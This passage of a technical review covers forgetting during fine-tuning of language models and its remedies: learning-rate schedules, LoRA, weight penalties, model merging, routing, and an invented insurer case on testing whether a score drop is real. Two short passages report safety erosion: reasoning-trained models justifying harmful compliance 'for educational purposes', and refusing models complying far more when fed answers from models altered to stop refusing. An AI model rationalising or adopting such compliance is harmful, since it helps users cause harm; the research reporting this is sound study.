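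Chen and colleagues' runs at a low learning rate fell short of the target score. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since large batches and a low rate give the model only a few small updates. Joshi and colleagues found that smaller batches generally matched or improved the target gain without more forgetting, as long as the rate stayed below the point where severe forgetting began. Training for three epochs instead of two at a low rate helped only slightly.

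Long reasoning traces are a harder case. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with correct reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. They usually used a learning rate of 5e-5, ten times Lin and colleagues' higher rate. After one epoch (80 steps), the model was much better at maths but worse at following instructions and at open conversation. A smaller learning rate made this poor transfer worse.

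The researchers then continued training to eight epochs. Many scores outside maths dipped, recovered and ended higher than they had started. The table compares the final scores with those from other training sets and schedules.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME maths (%) | LiveCodeBench coding (%) | GPQA science (%) | IFEval instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
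| 20,480 examples, 8 epochs, batches of 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| About 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, batches of 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 examples, 1 epoch, batches of 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Lower-quality solutions (NuminaMath), default schedule | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The three schedules in the middle rows all used 640 steps. Training eight times on a small set worked better than training once on a set eight times as large, so the model seems to need repetition to learn long reasoning. The last row shows that a long schedule doesn't make up for poor data, since coding fell by 17 points and instruction following by 11.

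These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which have no settled way of answering questions, so SFT could teach them one that also helped with coding and science. An instruction-tuned model already has a settled way of answering and can lose it. Base models don't always recover either. InternLM2.5-20B-Base ended at 46.9% on instruction following, down from 51.1%. Long training on reasoning also made the models less safe, and some used phrases such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests.

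Answer length can help distinguish a model that needs more training from one that has had too much. In these runs, answers grew much longer during the dip and shortened as scores recovered. They started to lengthen again only under the most aggressive schedule, 16 epochs at a constant learning rate of 1e-4, which also lowered scores on most tests, including maths.

How long to train also depends on what the examples teach. If they contain many new facts, Gekhman and colleagues' results are still a reason to stop early.

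### A rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues developed FINCH, a schedule that lowers the rate when the training loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. It rests on a bound for how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\leq C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}+C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The argument has two steps. The model's predictions on old tasks can change only in proportion to the length of the step, which is the rate times the gradient. The gradient, in turn, can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the loss. At a fixed rate, the bound is therefore highest when the loss is highest, usually at the start of training.

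Making the rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ keeps the first term constant. In practice, the software uses

$$\eta=\min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a running average of the loss, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ is 5e-5. With a base rate of 1e-5, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 5e-6, a loss of 0.25 gives 2e-5, and the rate reaches its cap at a loss of 0.04. Unlike token masking or reweighting, FINCH leaves the SFT loss unchanged, so unlikely tokens keep their full share of each update.

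The researchers tested it on three tasks that require a lot of new learning: facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician, a language with little text online. Each cell shows the task score, then the change in the average score on four general tests. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the starting model's, adjusted for ties.

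| Model and task | Ordinary SFT | SFT at a low rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
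| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

FINCH reduced the total loss of general ability from 61.9 points to 3.9, and its task scores were no more than 0.2 points below ordinary SFT's. The low fixed rate protected general ability almost as well, with a total loss of 4.9 points, but it learned less well, especially new facts, where it trailed FINCH by 15 to 18 points.

FINCH also preserved truthfulness better than ordinary SFT. After learning the new facts, Qwen3-4B lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary SFT. The model's stated confidence became less reliable with both methods.

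The gap between FINCH and a well-tuned fixed rate may be smaller than it appears in the table, because Prashant and colleagues chose the ordinary SFT runs by target score alone, a practice that Joshi and colleagues criticise. Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs on the same kind of chemistry questions lost only 1.4 points of general performance, though they used a different model.

The comparison also doesn't show whether FINCH benefits from tying the learning rate to the loss. FINCH tends to raise the rate throughout training, while most schedules warm up briefly and then lower it. Raising the rate on a fixed timetable might have worked as well, but none of the other methods did this.

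### LoRA limits directions, not distance

LoRA replaces the full update to a weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which makes

$$2\times4{,}096\times16=131{,}072$$

numbers, or 0.78% of the original. The update can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. Nothing in the formula limits how large the change in those directions can be, so LoRA doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to where it started.

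Later results often fit the title of Biderman and colleagues' 2024 comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, when researchers tune each method only for the target task. Across six comparisons by Prashant and colleagues, general-capability scores fell by a total of 36.4 points with LoRA and 61.9 with full fine-tuning. LoRA learned the new facts and Galician about as well as full fine-tuning did, but in chemistry with Qwen3-4B it scored 51.7%, compared with 62.5% for full fine-tuning.

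Shuttleworth and colleagues complicated this account, also in 2024, by examining the trained weight matrices. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA tended to add strong new directions, which they called intruder dimensions, that barely resembled any in the original matrix. Weakening these directions after training made the model predict its pretraining text better, with little loss on the new task.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenge the idea that LoRA offers a better trade-off than full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates, saved checkpoints along the way, and compared the best combinations of learning and forgetting each method reached. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off when they trained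 Llama on maths problems.

The two findings are compatible. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the 2024 result. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the developer lowers its learning rate, so LoRA's main advantage is its much lower memory use. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

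Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can be unfair to LoRA, which often needs a higher one. In Lin and colleagues' tests at 1e-6, LoRA averaged 18.1% on the medical task, compared with 53.4% for full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues used 1e-5 for every method with a 205-million-parameter model, and LoRA learned less and forgot more. Prashant and colleagues tried learning rates of 2e-4 and higher for LoRA and got much better results.

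### Matching the optimiser to pretraining

In their comparison, Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did best when it used the same optimiser as pretraining. They pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon, a newer optimiser, then fine-tuned each version with both optimisers on maths, coding and general instructions. The matching optimiser gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for both versions. Plain gradient descent also produced reasonably good results on the tasks, but caused much more forgetting.

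Their explanation starts from the idea that an optimiser chooses the step that lowers the loss most within a certain distance:

$$W_{t+1}=\underset{\|W-W_t\|\leq R}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \langle G_t,\,W-W_t\rangle.$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient and $R$ is the largest distance allowed. Optimisers differ in how they measure that distance. AdamW roughly limits the largest change to any single weight, while Muon limits how much the whole matrix can stretch any input. Over a long pretraining run, each rule leaves its own pattern in the model's activations, which were sparser with AdamW than with Muon. Fine-tuning steps that follow the same rule as pretraining fit this pattern and disturb less of what the model has learned.

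Many open models were pretrained with AdamW, so fine-tuning with AdamW usually matches the pretraining optimiser. Some recent large models used Muon or a related optimiser, and a developer can check which one in the model's technical report. The evidence for fine-tuning Muon-pretrained models with Muon comes only from GPT-2-small, because Liu and colleagues had no suitable larger model pretrained with it.

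### Penalties on weight change

A developer can also limit weight change directly by adding a penalty to the loss. The simplest, L2 regularisation towards the starting weights, treats every weight equally:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

It differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values.

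Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives more protection to weights that matter more for old tasks. At the end of pretraining, the loss on old data is near a minimum, so a small change $\Delta\theta$ raises it by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. A full $H$ would have a row and a column for every weight, far too many to store. The method keeps only one number per weight, $F_i$, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on old data:

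$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

Suppose two weights each move by 0.01, $\lambda$ is 1, and their values of $F_i$ are 100 and 1. L2 adds 0.00005 to the loss for each weight. Elastic weight consolidation adds 0.005 for the first and 0.00005 for the second, so training tends to move the second weight rather than the first. To estimate $F_i$, the developer needs old data or a substitute, such as text generated by the starting model.

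The L2 penalty helped little in recent comparisons. In Lin and colleagues' tests at a learning rate of 5e-6, it raised the average general score from 38.1% to 39.5% and left the medical score almost unchanged. In Prashant and colleagues' six comparisons, it reduced the total drop in general scores only from 61.9 to 59.4 points. Both teams took baseline settings from the same earlier paper, and Prashant and colleagues tested only one strength, 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have done more. Neither team tested elastic weight consolidation, which assigns a separate importance to each weight.

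Plain L2 may also do little to prevent forgetting at any strength, because it limits the size of the weight change, which predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network and did not predict it in Joshi and colleagues' runs. The KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used is more direct because it limits changes in the model's predictions.

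## Can the original model be kept and its specialist version used only where needed?

A developer can accept forgetting in the fine-tuned copy (the specialist) and keep the original model to make up for it. In recent tests, using both models to produce each answer recovered most of the lost general ability but took extra memory or time. Averaging their weights produces a single model that needs no extra memory or time to run, but this can remove much of the specialist's improvement in the target domain.

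### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging merges the two models into one:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights, $\theta_1$ is the specialist's weights, and $\alpha$ is the mixing coefficient. The result is the starting model at $\alpha=0$ and the specialist at $\alpha=1$. If training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.24, $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.22. A lower $\alpha$ usually protects general ability but gives up some of the gain on the target domain. Scores don't change in proportion to the weights, so half the weight change may bring much less than half the gain.

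The developer therefore has to test several values of $\alpha$ on real questions and general tests. Making each mixture takes little compute. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which uses merging to address the poorer match between confidence and accuracy after instruction tuning, reports that merging needs no further training and no GPU.

Lin and colleagues tested weight averaging as a baseline on their medical calculation task, at the lower learning rate of 1e-6. It raised the average general score of their three instruction-tuned models from 69.2% to 72.7% but lowered the medical score from 53.4% to 19.8%. Nearly all the general improvement came from Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B gained 0.4 points on the general score and lost 40 points on the medical task. The low learning rate had already protected the Qwen models, so there was little general ability for averaging to recover.

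*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a much better outcome from combining a pretrained language model with its fine-tuned version. The combined model preserved general knowledge and beat the fine-tuned version even in the fine-tuning domain. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can change a model too much, so moving it partway back toward the original improves it. Lin and colleagues trained their models gently, so those models may not have changed too much. Averaging is therefore worth trying on a specialist trained at a high learning rate, but is less promising for one that has only just learned its task.

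Other merging methods treat individual weights differently. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites work by Matena and Raffel that uses Fisher information, the measure of importance in elastic weight consolidation. If a weight matters much more to one model than to the other, the merged weight stays close to the first model's value.

### What a removable adapter protects

A LoRA adapter is an addition to the model, and removing it restores the original exactly. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) therefore leaves LoRA out of its chart of forgetting. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on maths, by contrast, substantially lowered the model's scores on three general tests.

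Keeping the adapter separate leaves the original weights unchanged, but answers given while it is active come from those weights plus the adapter's additions, so they can show all the forgetting that LoRA allows. Suppose a telecoms company switches its adapter on for fault reports and off for everything else. The original model still handles a request to summarise a meeting with its full ability, but a customer who reports a fault in Polish and asks for a numbered list gets the specialist version, which may reply in English and ignore the request for a list.

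*HyperRepair* instead freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a removable path that repairs general ability. Switching the path off restores the specialist's original predictions, so this guarantee also covers only the stored model.

### Giving the specialist's answer to the starting model

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combine the models through ordinary text. For every question:

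1. The specialist answers, and the software removes any written-out reasoning.
2. The starting model receives the question, the specialist's answer and a fixed set of instructions.
3. The instructions tell it to keep the answer unless it finds a definite error or a broken requirement, and then to change as little as possible.

If the specialist runs out of tokens or repeats itself endlessly, the starting model answers alone. This happened with 3.7% of responses on MathIF, a test that combines maths problems with rules about format.

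The researchers tested 16 public maths and coding specialists based on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned three smaller models to estimate the nutrients in a meal. Before any repair, the specialists scored an average of 33.2 points lower than their starting models on general abilities. The average loss is 23.7 points if two nutrition measures, which fell by about 75 points each, are excluded.

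| Ability (%) | Starting model | Specialist | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME maths | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MathIF, all format rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| LiveCodeBench coding | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval), coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Questions in a conversation, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
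| Recognising that a request is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Explaining nutrients in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The maths specialists gained 24.4 points in correct answers on MathIF but lost 28.8 points in following the format rules. The combined system kept 23.4 points (96%) of the gain and recovered 24.5 points (85%) of the loss.

In one MathIF problem, the model had to find a polynomial remainder and write everything in lowercase. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used only lowercase but made an arithmetic mistake. Its specialist version, OpenThinker2-32B, found the right remainder but used capitals, including $R$ for the remainder. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was given the specialist's answer, it kept the calculation and changed the capitals to lowercase.

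Many of the general measures test format or language, which a second model can easily correct. The multilingual maths test, for instance, checked only whether the model wrote the word for "answer" in the right language. The results are therefore stronger evidence about following instructions than about recovering lost knowledge.

Reviewing an answer did not by itself produce the improvement. When the starting nutrition models reviewed their own answers, their average error stayed at about 36, compared with 18.4 when they saw the specialist's answers. When the specialists reviewed their own answers, they recognised only 17.9% of the requests unrelated to food.

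The starting model still has to be good enough to edit the specialist's answer. With 7-billion-parameter models, the combined system scored 7.5 points lower than the starting model alone at following the MathIF format rules, because it often returned only the final answer. With 32-billion-parameter models, the gap was 1.8 points. Repeating the question after the specialist's answer also helped, raising the share of answers that followed all the rules from 36.1% to 45.8%.

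Tang and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage to general questions. Suppose the specialist's answer never reduces the probability the starting model gives to any relevant domain by more than a fraction $\rho$. The model's error, measured as a KL divergence from ideal answers, then rises by at most $-\log(1-\rho)$, which is about 0.105 for $\rho=0.1$. They don't measure $\rho$ in a real model, so the result explains when the method should work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

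The method needs only text, so the second model can be a commercial one whose weights are secret. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average nutrition error of 17.4, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. With Qwen's answers as input, Gemini's error fell to 14.1.

### Choosing a model for each token

*CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) presents critical-point routing, a method that combines the two models during text generation. It uses the specialist only at tokens where the original model would probably make a mistake.

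To find such tokens, the researchers compare each model's most likely next token with the reference answers in the domain training set. If the starting model is right, the token gets the label 0. If it is wrong and the specialist is right, the token is a critical point and gets the label 1. Training ignores tokens that both models get wrong.

A small network, the router, learns to predict these labels from the starting model's internal activations. It combines a summary of the whole question with the state at the current token and outputs a probability $r_t$ that the specialist is needed. The software smooths this value so that it doesn't switch back and forth at every token:

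$$m_t=0.5\,m_{t-1}+0.5\,r_t.$$

The next token comes from a mixture of the two models' predictions,

$$p(x_t)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{start}}(x_t)+\lambda_t\,p_{\text{specialist}}(x_t).$$

If $m_t$ is below 0.35, $\lambda_t$ is 0 and only the starting model is used. If $m_t$ is above 0.65, $\lambda_t$ is 1 and only the specialist is used. Otherwise, $\lambda_t=m_t$. Suppose the router outputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for three consecutive tokens as an answer reaches a calculation. The smoothed values $m_t$ are 0.05, 0.475 and 0.69, so the starting model generates the first token, both models contribute to the second, and the specialist generates the third.

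A simpler alternative averages the two models' predictions equally at every token, without a router. The table compares both methods in maths and medicine, with three tests in each domain and three general tests of knowledge, common sense and science.

| Average accuracy (%) | Starting model | Specialist | Averaged predictions | Critical-point routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, maths | 40.8 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
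| General tests | 59.2 | 52.5 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, maths | 38.3 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| General tests | 63.4 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, medicine | 40.1 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| General tests | 59.2 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| General tests | 63.4 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 64.4 |

Routing had a higher domain average than the specialist in all four cases, and its general scores were at most 0.5 points below the starting model's. But on the dataset the specialist was trained on, routing scored lower than the specialist in three of the four cases. Gemma, for example, scored 66.8% with routing and 75.7% with the specialist alone on PubMedQA, its medical training task. Routing made up for this on medical exam questions from other sources, where general ability probably helps more.

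Recovery was also less complete when the specialist differed more from the original model. Fine-tuning on financial calculations raised Gemma's score on them from 23.8% to 55.8% but cut its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, from 54.2% to 25.3%. Routing scored 45.9% on the calculations and 46.9% on MMLU, still 7.3 points below the original model's MMLU score. With a much stronger public maths specialist based on Llama3.1-8B, routing restored general ability but kept only about three quarters of the 47-point maths gain.

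These specialists started from pretrained models that had not learned to follow instructions. They were also trained at a learning rate of 2e-5, twenty times the lower rate in Lin and colleagues' tests, so a lower rate might have left less to recover. In a separate test of open-ended requests, a judge model preferred the routed answers over the starting model's answers 67.0% of the time, and preferred the specialist's answers over the starting model's 76.5% of the time.

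### Questions that need both abilities

Switching adapters, or sending each question to one of two models, works only if one model can answer the whole question. Tang and colleagues measured this limit with an imaginary perfect router that always picks the better of the two finished answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and followed all the format rules.

| Successful answers (%) | Starting model | Specialist | Perfect choice between them | SFT-as-context |
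|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with format rules | 21.1 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 30.7 |
| Coding with exactly three comment lines | 6.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 20.7 |

SFT-as-context beat even the perfect choice, because it can correct the format of a right answer. It still failed on more than two thirds of the questions, so combining the models doesn't make the answers to such requests reliable.

Averaging predictions can fail badly on these questions. The nutrition specialists had learned to write "contributes" after the name of a food, whatever the user's language. Suppose the user writes in Spanish, and a specialist gives "contributes" a probability of 0.98 and the right Spanish word almost 0, while the starting model gives them 0 and 0.7. The averages are 0.49 and about 0.35, so the English word remains more likely. In a test of 100 meal descriptions in other languages, averaging Qwen3-8B's predictions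 with its specialist's produced replies in the right language 36% of the time, compared with 67% for SFT-as-context.

Critical-point routing could avoid this by using the starting model to generate the word, but it could repeat the mistake where it blends the two models' outputs. Neither team tested it on questions that combine a domain task with strict rules about format or language.

### Memory and speed

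The measurements for routing and averaged predictions come from Ki and colleagues' tests. A single Gemma3-4B specialist used 8.1 GB of GPU memory.

| Method | Memory | Time or extra text | Domain and general ability in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | One model | Same as one model | Possible, but both may be weaker |
| Adapter switched for each request | One model plus a small adapter | Same as one model | No, one version writes the whole answer |
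| SFT-as-context | Two models, or one with an adapter | A second answer after the first | Yes, and tested |
| Averaged predictions | 16.2 GB | 1.9 to 2.3 times as long | Yes, but failed in the nutrition tests |
| Critical-point routing | 16.6 GB, or 8.8 GB with an adapter | 1.4 to 1.5 times as long | Yes, but not tested with strict rules |

An adapter removes most of the extra memory needed to keep both versions, because they share the original weights. But with critical-point routing, using an adapter lowered Gemma's average maths score from 56.1% to 53.4% and its average general score from 61.4% to 60.3%.

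Routing saves time by using the specialist to generate only about a third of the tokens. The specialist must still process the tokens it skipped before it can continue, but processing them in one batch is much faster than generating them one at a time.

SFT-as-context adds proportionally less text when the specialist's answers are long. The maths and coding specialists wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the second answer added at most 13%. The nutrition specialists wrote 415 tokens on average for English meals, and the starting model then wrote another 823, which tripled the total. A specialist trained on short question-answer pairs would be closer to the nutrition case. The user also has to wait for the specialist to finish before the final answer begins to appear.

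### When the specialist is wrong

Both systems depend on the specialist being better in its own field, and naive synthetic data can make it worse. SFT-as-context prompts the starting model to trust the specialist unless it finds a definite error, so a plausible false fact may pass through. Critical-point routing takes its labels from the training answers. If those answers contain a false visa rule and the specialist has learned it, the labels mark the specialist as right and the starting model as wrong, so the router learns to call the specialist where the specialist is wrong.

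Tang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem with seven models altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. The original models complied with 17% of such requests and the altered ones with 71%. When the originals received the altered models' answers, they complied with 62%. An original model that reliably refuses on its own may therefore stop refusing when given a specialist's answer.

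## How should a drop be diagnosed, and which remedy should be tried first?

A developer whose model scores worse after fine-tuning should check that the drop is real and find its cause with a few controlled training runs before choosing a remedy. The cause matters because a method that prevents forgetting, such as replay, does not correct false answers in the training set. The starting model should stay in use until a fine-tuned model beats it on fresh questions.

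In an invented example, an insurer fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on 4,000 question-answer pairs that another model wrote from the insurer's policy documents. On 500 real customer questions, the score falls from 70% to 67%. The fine-tuned model misses 40 questions that the starting model answered correctly, and correctly answers 25 that the starting model missed.

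### Is the drop real?

Both models answered the same questions, so the insurer can compare them question by question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that McNemar published in 1947 for paired results like these. It uses only the questions on which the two models differ. With $b$ answers newly wrong and $c$ newly right,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-25}{\sqrt{65}}\approx1.9.$$

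If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold ($z$ = 1.96), so the evidence for a drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

The version of the test matters this close to the threshold. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the gap between $b$ and $c$, which raises the insurer's 6% to 8%. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact test for drops only, which gives 4%. A developer should pick one version before seeing the results.

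Ignoring the pairing would make the evidence look much weaker. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error based on the difference $d_i$ on each question, here −1 for newly wrong, 1 for newly right and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}\approx1.6\text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of 6.2 points to a rise of 0.2. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points and a $z$ of only 1.0.

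More questions would settle the matter. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of cases. If 13% of answers change, as they did here, a 3-point difference requires

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.13}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}130.$$

Miller also warns that related questions carry less information than independent ones. On one reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The insurer would have the same problem if most of its 500 questions concerned a handful of policies.

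Sampling several answers to each question can also reduce the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the variation between a model's answers to one question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software problems, $z$ rose from 1.7 to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. In Miller's worked example, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

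A model's answers can vary between runs even when its weights stay the same. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, in some cases with different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores flipped. At that rate, 7 to 14 of the insurer's 500 questions would flip, far fewer than the 65 that flipped after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly changed the model's answers, but it is still uncertain whether it made them worse overall.

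### Ruling out measurement faults

**A changed chat template** can change a score more than fine-tuning does. The template is the layout of markers and line breaks that separates a user's message from the model's reply. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, so a new layout changes its input. In *CaLLM* (2026), a Gemma 3 baseline without further training averaged 0.31 on one group of tasks with a generic instruction layout and 0.21 with its own chat format. On another group, the two formats scored almost the same.

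No single prompt format is always best. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models did best on maths with their own templates. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the chat template lowered maths accuracy for all six models tested. Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on the layout of its training examples. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) reports a significant fall in accuracy when the test prompt differed from the training prompt, and *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) found that models trained on one template often did worse with others.

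The insurer should therefore test both models with both the original layout and the one in the training data. If the fine-tuned model scores below the original model with only one layout, the layout is the likely cause. The insurer should also compare the token IDs of a complete training prompt and a complete test prompt, because prompts that look identical can differ in their tokens. Raschka warns in *Why Prompt Templates Matter* that software can insert the same start or end marker twice unnoticed. According to *Chat Templates*, the user has to turn the template on in LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation tool, and doing so also removes the default space before the answer.

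Testing the starting model badly causes the opposite error, an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting models' scores. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when tested properly.

**Answers that the scorer can't parse** count as wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% for other prompts. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. Developers should save complete replies so they can rescore them, and should read the ones that changed.

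**Answers cut short** by the length limit also look like lost ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues found reasoning models very sensitive to this limit. A developer should count how many of each model's answers reach it, then rerun those questions with a higher limit. A model may never stop on its own if its training examples lacked an end-of-turn marker, which is a real fault but easy to fix.

**Leakage** occurs when validation questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training set. It usually raises the fine-tuned score, so it is more likely to hide a drop than to cause one. Searching for long shared phrases and near-duplicate questions will find most cases, and splitting the data by source document prevents many.

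In the invented case, the insurer's staff read the 65 changed answers and find that six of those newly marked wrong are correct. The fine-tuned model had written amounts in words, and the scorer looked for digits. The staff fix the scorer and rescore both models. They also find near-copies of 20 validation questions in the training data. The fine-tuned model answered all 20 correctly, and the starting model answered 12 correctly.

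| Invented case | Questions | Starting model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Newly wrong | Newly right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 500 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 40 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Scorer fixed | 500 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 34 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Leaked questions removed | 480 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 34 | 17 | 2.4 |

The scorer had made the drop look larger than it was, while leakage had hidden part of it. Because the staff made these corrections after seeing the results, they collect 1,800 new questions to confirm the drop. They set aside 600 for the final decision and test both models on the other 1,200. This time 96 answers are newly wrong and 60 are newly right, a drop of 3 points with a $z$ of 2.9. Instruction following has also fallen, by 11 points.

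### Comparisons that separate the causes

Each diagnostic run should change only one thing about the training. If a run uses fewer examples, it needs a control with the same number of randomly chosen examples and the same number of training steps. Otherwise, the model may have improved only because it trained less.

| Comparison | Result and likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
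| Earlier checkpoints | The score peaks early, then falls: training lasted too long | Overfitting and learning new facts can both cause a late fall |
| Lower learning rate | The general drop shrinks and the target gain holds: the steps were too large | If the target gain also changes, the model may simply have learned less |
| Real data only | Real examples help and equally many synthetic ones hurt: the synthetic set is at fault | The real examples may resemble the validation set more closely |
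| Checked synthetic data only | It beats a random synthetic set of the same size: wrong answers | The check may also have removed difficult questions or new facts |
| Known facts only | The drop disappears: new facts | This filter also removes wrong answers |
| Answers rephrased by the starting model | The drop disappears with the same facts: unfamiliar wording or a uniform format | Rewriting may have corrected errors or left out new facts |

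The first step is to evaluate earlier checkpoints, because this needs no further training if the developer saved them. If the score is already low at the first checkpoint, overfitting is unlikely, though a base model's score can dip early and recover as it learns long reasoning. The next remedy to try is a lower learning rate, because it needs no new data.

Wrong answers and new facts are the easiest causes to confuse. A filter for known facts, like Gekhman and colleagues', keeps only the answers that the starting model can already give. A good model will rarely give a false reference answer, so the filter discards it along with the true but unknown facts. Checking all the answers against the source documents before filtering separates the two causes. If training on only the true but unknown facts still causes the drop, wrong answers can't be the explanation.

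If training on real examples also lowers the score, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the amount of training or human wording to which the model assigns low probability than a fault specific to synthetic data. Narrow coverage mostly limits the gain, so it needs a different check. The developer can group the validation questions by topic and compare scores on topics that have many training examples with scores on topics that have few.

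The insurer runs these comparisons on its 1,200 questions. It also has 400 real question-answer pairs, none of them from the validation set.

| Invented training run | Training pairs | Target gain (points) | Drop in instruction following (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic data | 4,000 | −3.0 | 11 |
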